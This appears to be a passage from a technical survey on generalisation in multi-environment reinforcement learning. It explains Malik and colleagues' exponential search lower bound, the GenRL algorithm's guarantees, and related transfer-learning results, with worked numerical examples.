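An agent doesn't need to work out which environment it is in if a single policy is nearly optimal in all of them. But training may not find that policy in a reasonable number of trials. Most of the sampling bounds described earlier cover the number of training environments but not the amount of searching needed to find a policy.

Malik and colleagues prove that finding a policy that is optimal in every environment can take exponentially many trials, even if such a policy exists, the environments are similar, and each one is easy to solve alone.

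### Weak and Strong Proximity

As in Malik and colleagues' version of the simulation lemma, the environments share the same states and actions, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. The agent looks for a policy with a high mean value over a distribution of environments. Malik and colleagues' Weak Proximity condition has two parts.

- The environments are close in the lemma's sense, with rewards that differ by at most ξ_r and transitions that differ by at most ξ_tr.
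- From the starting state, one deterministic policy comes within α of the best possible value in every environment.

Strong Proximity also requires this policy to come within α of the best value from every other state, including states it would never visit.

For example, suppose a robot always starts at the front door of whichever warehouse it is in. One delivery point is open in every warehouse, and the others are open only in some. A policy that always goes to the point that is always open satisfies Weak Proximity with α = 0. But from a distant wing, the best delivery point may depend on the warehouse. If it does, no single policy is optimal from that wing in every warehouse, so Strong Proximity fails.

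Malik and colleagues also assume that each environment is easy to solve on its own. Every action in every state has d numerical features, and a linear policy takes the action with the highest weighted sum of features. In every environment some linear policy is optimal, and a known algorithm finds one with on the order of |A|Hᵏ queries, where |A| is the number of actions and k is a constant of at least 3.

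In each query, the agent chooses an environment, a state and an action, then observes the reward and the next state. This gives it more freedom than a real robot, which can't jump to an arbitrary state. The agent may also draw any number of environments without the draws counting as queries. A lower bound that holds under these conditions also holds for agents with less freedom.

### One good path among many decoys

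The lower bound concerns families of environments with identical transitions, reward differences of order 1/H, and one policy that is exactly optimal in every environment. In some of these families, an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in H or in d, whichever number is smaller, to have at least a ½ probability of finding a policy whose mean value is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's.

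The proof uses a tree of choices. In a small version, an episode has four steps, and at each step the agent goes left (L) or right (R). The first two moves lead to one of four branches, and the last two lead to one of four endings within that branch. In each branch, one ending gives a reward of ½ for each of its two moves. The table shows the rewarded ending for each branch.

| | Branch LL | Branch LR | Branch RL | Branch RR |
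|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | LL | LL | LR | LL |
| Environment 2 | LR | LR | LR | LR |
| Environment 3 | RL | RL | LR | RL |
| Environment 4 | RR | RR | LR | RR |

The path RL-LR earns 1 in every environment, so it is the shared optimal policy. Every other branch contains a decoy that also earns 1, but the decoy's position depends on the environment. For example, the path LL-LL earns 1 in environment 1, ½ in environment 2 (where only its third move is rewarded), and 0 in the other two, for a mean of 0.375.

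Each environment is easy to solve alone, because the agent can pick any branch and look for the rewarded ending. But three of the four perfect paths in environment 1 are not perfect in every environment. Only branch RL contains evidence of the shared path, so the agent has to search the branches until it finds that one. Once it knows which ending is rewarded in the other branches, it can check a new branch with a single query.

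Checking four branches takes almost no time. In a tree with 100 steps, the first 50 moves lead to 2⁵⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁵. An agent that makes a million queries per second would need about 18 years to check half of them. If it settles for a decoy, its mean value is about 0.02. A path that leaves the shared path near the end also scores well, but it lies in the same branch as the shared path, so the agent still has to find that branch.

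In Malik and colleagues' full construction, the first moves within a branch earn no reward, which makes a single environment harder to solve but still manageable. With H = 100 and k = 3, about the first 21 moves in each branch earn nothing and the remaining 29 earn about 0.034 each. An agent can solve one environment by checking the roughly 2 million states where the rewards in a branch might begin, then following the rewards. The features are random vectors that contain no information about where the rewards are.

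The agent has enough training environments here. Any two different environments are enough to identify the shared path in principle, because no other path earns 1 in both. Even the finite-class formula, applied to all 2¹⁰⁰ paths, requires only about 2,300 environments for a shortfall of at most 1/4. Ye and colleagues' OMERM algorithm would eventually find the path, but its bound on the number of training episodes grows with the number of states, which is about 10³⁰ in this tree.

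The problem remains even if the agent can learn in the test environment. Malik and colleagues prove that pre-training needs exponentially many queries to reduce the number of test queries to well below |A|Hᵏ. Without that many pre-training queries, an agent does about as well by solving each new environment from scratch.

### When the transitions differ

A similar construction works when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ. The first half of the episode is a tree of choices, and each path through it leads to a separate corridor that takes up the second half. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the end of a corridor. In most corridors, it has a 10/H chance on each step of falling into a state that gives no reward. With H = 100, it gets through such a corridor with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

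One corridor is safe in every environment. Each of the other branches of the tree also has a safe corridor, but its position depends on the environment. Moves towards a safe corridor have a small chance of taking the robot straight to the reward, which keeps single environments easy because the robot can find the way by trying each move many times. The branches start halfway through the tree. There are about 17 million of them for H = 100, far fewer than before, but the number still grows exponentially with H.

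### A narrow gap between trivial and intractable

By the simulation lemma's regret bound, reward differences of up to 0.00125 are harmless when H = 100 and the tolerance is 1/4. In the 100-step tree, the rewards differ by 0.02, only 16 times as much, and the search is already exponential.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the largest difference in rewards and transitions is the wrong measure of similarity for this purpose. Their positive result supports this, because it places no limit on how much the rewards differ.

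### GenRL

This result applies to the GenRL algorithm, which requires Strong Proximity and deterministic transitions that are the same in every environment. It also needs an oracle, a procedure that estimates the best achievable value from any state of a given environment. The estimate may be too low by up to β but never too high. GenRL chooses one action at a time, as follows.

1. Draw n environments.
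2. In each one, repeat the actions chosen so far. This leads to the same state in every environment, because the transitions are shared and deterministic.
3. Try each possible next action, and add its reward to the oracle's estimate for the state it leads to.
4. Average these totals over the n environments and choose the action with the highest average.
5. Move on to the next step and start again with new environments.

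Unlike in the lower bound, the agent here can't jump between states. It has to start every episode from the initial state, and each environment it draws counts toward the resources used.

Step 4 would fail in the tree. Every branch contains a path worth 1 in every environment, so the best values average 1 for both first moves, and the agent can't use these averages to choose between them. In a decoy branch of the small tree, the best values average 1, but the best single path averages only 0.375. Strong Proximity rules out this discrepancy by requiring one policy to be nearly optimal from the start of every branch in all the environments.

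With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean value of GenRL's policy falls short of the best by at most

ε + 3αH + 3βH,

if it draws n = (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ) environments at each step. For H = 100, two actions, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, n is about 9 million. (Hoeffding's inequality, as the proof applies it, actually requires twice that.) Even with the doubled number, all 100 steps together take about 180 billion actions, plus the oracle's own queries. This is a lot, but the tree has about 10³⁰ paths.

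The error terms include a factor of H because the agent can make a small mistake at every step. With α = β = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.16. With α = β = 0.001, it is at most 0.7, and at 0.0015 the bound is vacuous. The bound is therefore useful only if the shared policy is very close to optimal everywhere and the oracle is very accurate.

Malik and colleagues prove that every algorithm loses at least about βH/log₂(50q) in some cases, where q is the number of queries. When one part of the tree is better by β, an agent relying on an oracle with an error of β may be unable to tell which part it is, so it may choose wrongly there and again further down. For 180 billion queries and H = 100, this lower bound is about 2β, while GenRL's bound allows a loss of 300β. Malik and colleagues suspect that the α term must also grow with H, but they have no proof.

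### How much the result proves

The lower bound describes a worst case, in which the shared path is hidden in one of an enormous number of branches and nothing outside that branch indicates where it is. Real tasks usually provide more clues. In a warehouse, for instance, neighbouring routes tend to lead to similar places, so finding a fairly good route helps the robot find a better one. Ordinary training can find a good shared policy for some families of environments, as it did in Mráz and Biedenkapp's CartPole tests. The theorem shows only that similarity, a shared optimal policy and easy individual environments aren't enough to guarantee that training will find such a policy.

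The positive result is also narrow. Only the rewards may differ between environments, and GenRL produces a fixed list of actions that stays the same even if something unexpected happens. Malik and colleagues describe this as a toy setting. They argue that the exact condition separating tractable families from intractable ones lies between Weak and Strong Proximity, unless one assumes that individual environments are even easier to solve.

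The lower bound also applies to representation learning, in which an agent learns to describe similar states with similar lists of numbers. If a representation would make the search easy, learning it must take exponentially many queries in the worst case. To prove a positive result, researchers therefore have to assume that the tasks share some structure and that the source tasks reveal it.

### Tasks that help to explore one another

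*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a varied set of tasks can make exploration easier. If a goal lies 100 steps down a hallway and an episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that moves forward or backward at random reaches the goal with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If training also includes 99 tasks with goals 1 to 99 steps away, the agent soon learns to reach the nearest goal, and the policy for each goal then takes it to within one step of the next.

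The agent explores each task with slightly randomised versions of the policies for all the tasks. Even for the furthest goal, once the agent can reach the one before it, each episode has at least about a one in 2 million chance of success. The general theorem requires that whenever the policy for some task is poor, the policies for the other tasks lead the agent to experience that can improve it. One set of tasks that meets this requirement has the same transitions in every task and rewards each feature separately at each step.

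In an experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, agents trained on medium-height obstacles did best, mastering an average of 41.6 out of 121 tasks, compared with 28.1 for those trained on low obstacles and 11.5 for those trained on high ones. The theorem, however, provides a separate policy for each source task and doesn't guarantee performance on a new task. It also doesn't make Malik and colleagues' tree any easier, because the difficulty there doesn't come from the individual tasks.

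### Shared rooms and changing doors

*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) assumes that the states form clusters, like the rooms of a building. Moving around within a room works the same way in every task, and only the exits change, for example because some doors are locked. The agent finds the exits during training and then plans a new task as a sequence of exits instead of individual steps.

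With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 exits, the main term in the number of training queries is 400 times smaller than it would be if the agent learned every transition in every task. For one family of test tasks, an agent that ignores the rooms has regret at least on the order of 2^(H/2) times the regret bound for an agent that uses them.

The training tasks must make the exits detectable. An exit's transitions must differ noticeably between tasks, and every exit must matter for a good score in at least one task. The tasks must also vary enough that borrowing an open door from one would improve the best score in another. The agent still has to learn in the test task, because it doesn't know in advance which doors are open.

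### Shared representations

In a low-rank MDP, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of d features of the current state and action. In *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022) assume that the source and target tasks share these unknown features. They also assume that the target's transitions combine those of the source tasks, so any transition possible in the target is also possible in at least one source.

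The algorithm learns the features from the source tasks and keeps them fixed in the target, where it learns only how to use them. Its total regret over T target episodes is of order ᾱH²d^1.5√T, where ᾱ is 1 if the target is a simple mixture of the sources and larger if the target often leads to states that are rare in the sources. With ᾱ = 1, H = 10 and d = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth of the largest possible reward after about 1.25 million episodes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states.

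This requires a simulator that the agent can set to any state. Without one, suppose the agent trains in a warehouse with red walls and another with blue walls. It might label aisles 1 and loading docks 2 in the red warehouse, and do the opposite in the blue one. Each labelling works perfectly in its own warehouse, but in a target with walls of both colours, label 1 could mean either an aisle or a dock. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in such cases, with probability at least ½, every policy that relies only on the learned features has regret of at least ½. Their algorithm avoids the problem by taking states from one source task and simulating the next step in another, which forces the labels to match across tasks.

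In a test on a simulated combination lock with 25 steps, the algorithm solved the target in about 7,800 episodes, while a leading method without pre-training needed about 181,000. When each source task had its own set of images, the version without a resettable simulator never solved the target within the episode limit.

Related papers make different assumptions about what the tasks share. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a low-dimensional structure in the rewards. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, assume such a structure in the values of actions and show that pooling recorded data from several tasks reduces the error in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of samples. *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (2024) learns a representation from recorded data on the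 source tasks, then uses recorded data on the target to plan a policy. As Wang and colleagues point out in their work on offline learning, methods of this kind typically need some interaction with the target, so they don't provide zero-shot guarantees.

### Shared causes

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) give a zero-shot guarantee in *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization*. They describe each state by a list of features and assume that some causal links between features exist in every environment. In their example, each environment is a person, and diet affects everyone's weight while caffeine affects only some people's. The agent learns the common links from a few environments and builds a model from them. It can then use the model to plan for a new environment without any trials there, but it must be given the new reward function.

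The guarantee depends on four assumptions.

- Each feature of the next state depends on only a few current features through the common links.
- In every environment, the true next-state distributions are within λ of the common model in L1 distance.
- The training environments have no causal links in common except those that all environments share.
- The effects specific to each training environment cancel out on average.

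The first assumption greatly reduces the data needed. Twenty features with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion states, but the required number of samples grows only with the cube of the number of features. The sample requirement still grows exponentially with the number of causes per feature.

The second assumption is essentially the closeness condition of the simulation lemma. If λ is 0, all the environments have identical transitions. Otherwise, the regret bound includes a term that training can't remove, equal to 2λSAH³ when the states have no further structure. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and λ = 0.01, this term is 400, although a policy's value can be at most 10. The simulation lemma, applied to an exactly learned common model, limits the regret to 0.45. Mutti and colleagues are right that some error is unavoidable without trials in the new environment, but their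 bound greatly overstates it. The causal structure makes the common model easier to learn, but no more accurate in an environment that differs from it.
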